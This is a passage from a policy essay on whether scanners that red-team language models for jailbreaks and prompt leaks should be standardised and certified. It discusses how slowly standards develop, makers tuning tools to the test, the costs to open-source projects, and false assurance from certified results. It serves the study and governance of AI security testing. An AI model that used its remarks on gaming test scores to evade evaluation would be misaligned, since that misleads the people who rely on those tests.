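Standards bodies work much more slowly than scanner developers. ISO registered its red-teaming project in April 2025, and the specification is still unfinished 18 months later. Garak has gone through several versions since the second Fujitsu study. NIST's *Outline* for a testing standard confines specific test methods to an appendix, partly because of their "lack of maturity". The EU's Joint Research Centre likewise describes safety benchmarks as still in development. A standard based on today's jailbreaks might be out of date by the time it was published.

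This is a good argument against putting attack prompts in a standard, but a much weaker one against standardising how error is measured. Rogan and Gladen's correction dates from 1978 and works for LLM judges, within its limits. Virus Bulletin has replaced its malware samples many times but still uses one set of malicious files and one of clean files. Waiting would also make scan report formats harder to change, because companies are already using them.

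Another objection is that makers would try to score well on the test instead of improving security. The perfect scores on the OWASP Benchmark show why this is a concern. The international network's guide warns of a related problem, that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. A standard could push makers to focus on testing for leaks of planted passwords and neglect testing for dangerous advice, which is harder to judge.

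Secret test items make it harder to tune a scanner to the answers, and separate results for each category show when a maker has abandoned one. Makers can still concentrate on the categories in the test. Some of that would be welcome, since current evaluators do badly on several of them. It becomes harmful if the list of categories stays the same while attackers change their methods, so the body in charge needs a budget for adding new items after the first edition.

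The burden on open-source projects may be harder to avoid. NVIDIA can afford a laboratory fee for garak, but a volunteer with a useful new scanner probably can't. If auditors could use only approved tools, a strict scheme might leave the market to scanners owned by model and chip companies, which would worsen the conflicts of interest the scheme was meant to control.

Putting the duty to test on companies that rely on scans, rather than on everyone who publishes a scanner, would help small projects. A bank that wanted to use a volunteer's tool could pay for the test, and the result could be made public for others to use. Public funding for the labels would lower the fee further. The Joint Research Centre recommends reserving the most expensive safety evaluations for some models. Graded accuracy levels would similarly spare scanners meant only for daily checks from the most expensive tests.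 Even so, some small projects would lose users to approved competitors.

False assurance is the most serious of these objections. A chatbot's maker could advertise a clean result from a "certified scanner", and customers might take this as proof that the chatbot is secure. But the certificate would cover only the scanner, and perhaps only for some kinds of attack. Virus Bulletin's experience suggests that small print may not prevent this misunderstanding.

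The usual reply is that scan reports already give false assurance without any certificate. A company can lower its reported attack success rate by switching scanners, and most readers can't tell how much the choice mattered. Measured error rates would at least give them something to check. But the reply holds only if the error rates and the untested attacks appear wherever the company advertises the result. If a scheme let companies use its name without disclosing both, buyers could be worse off than they are now.
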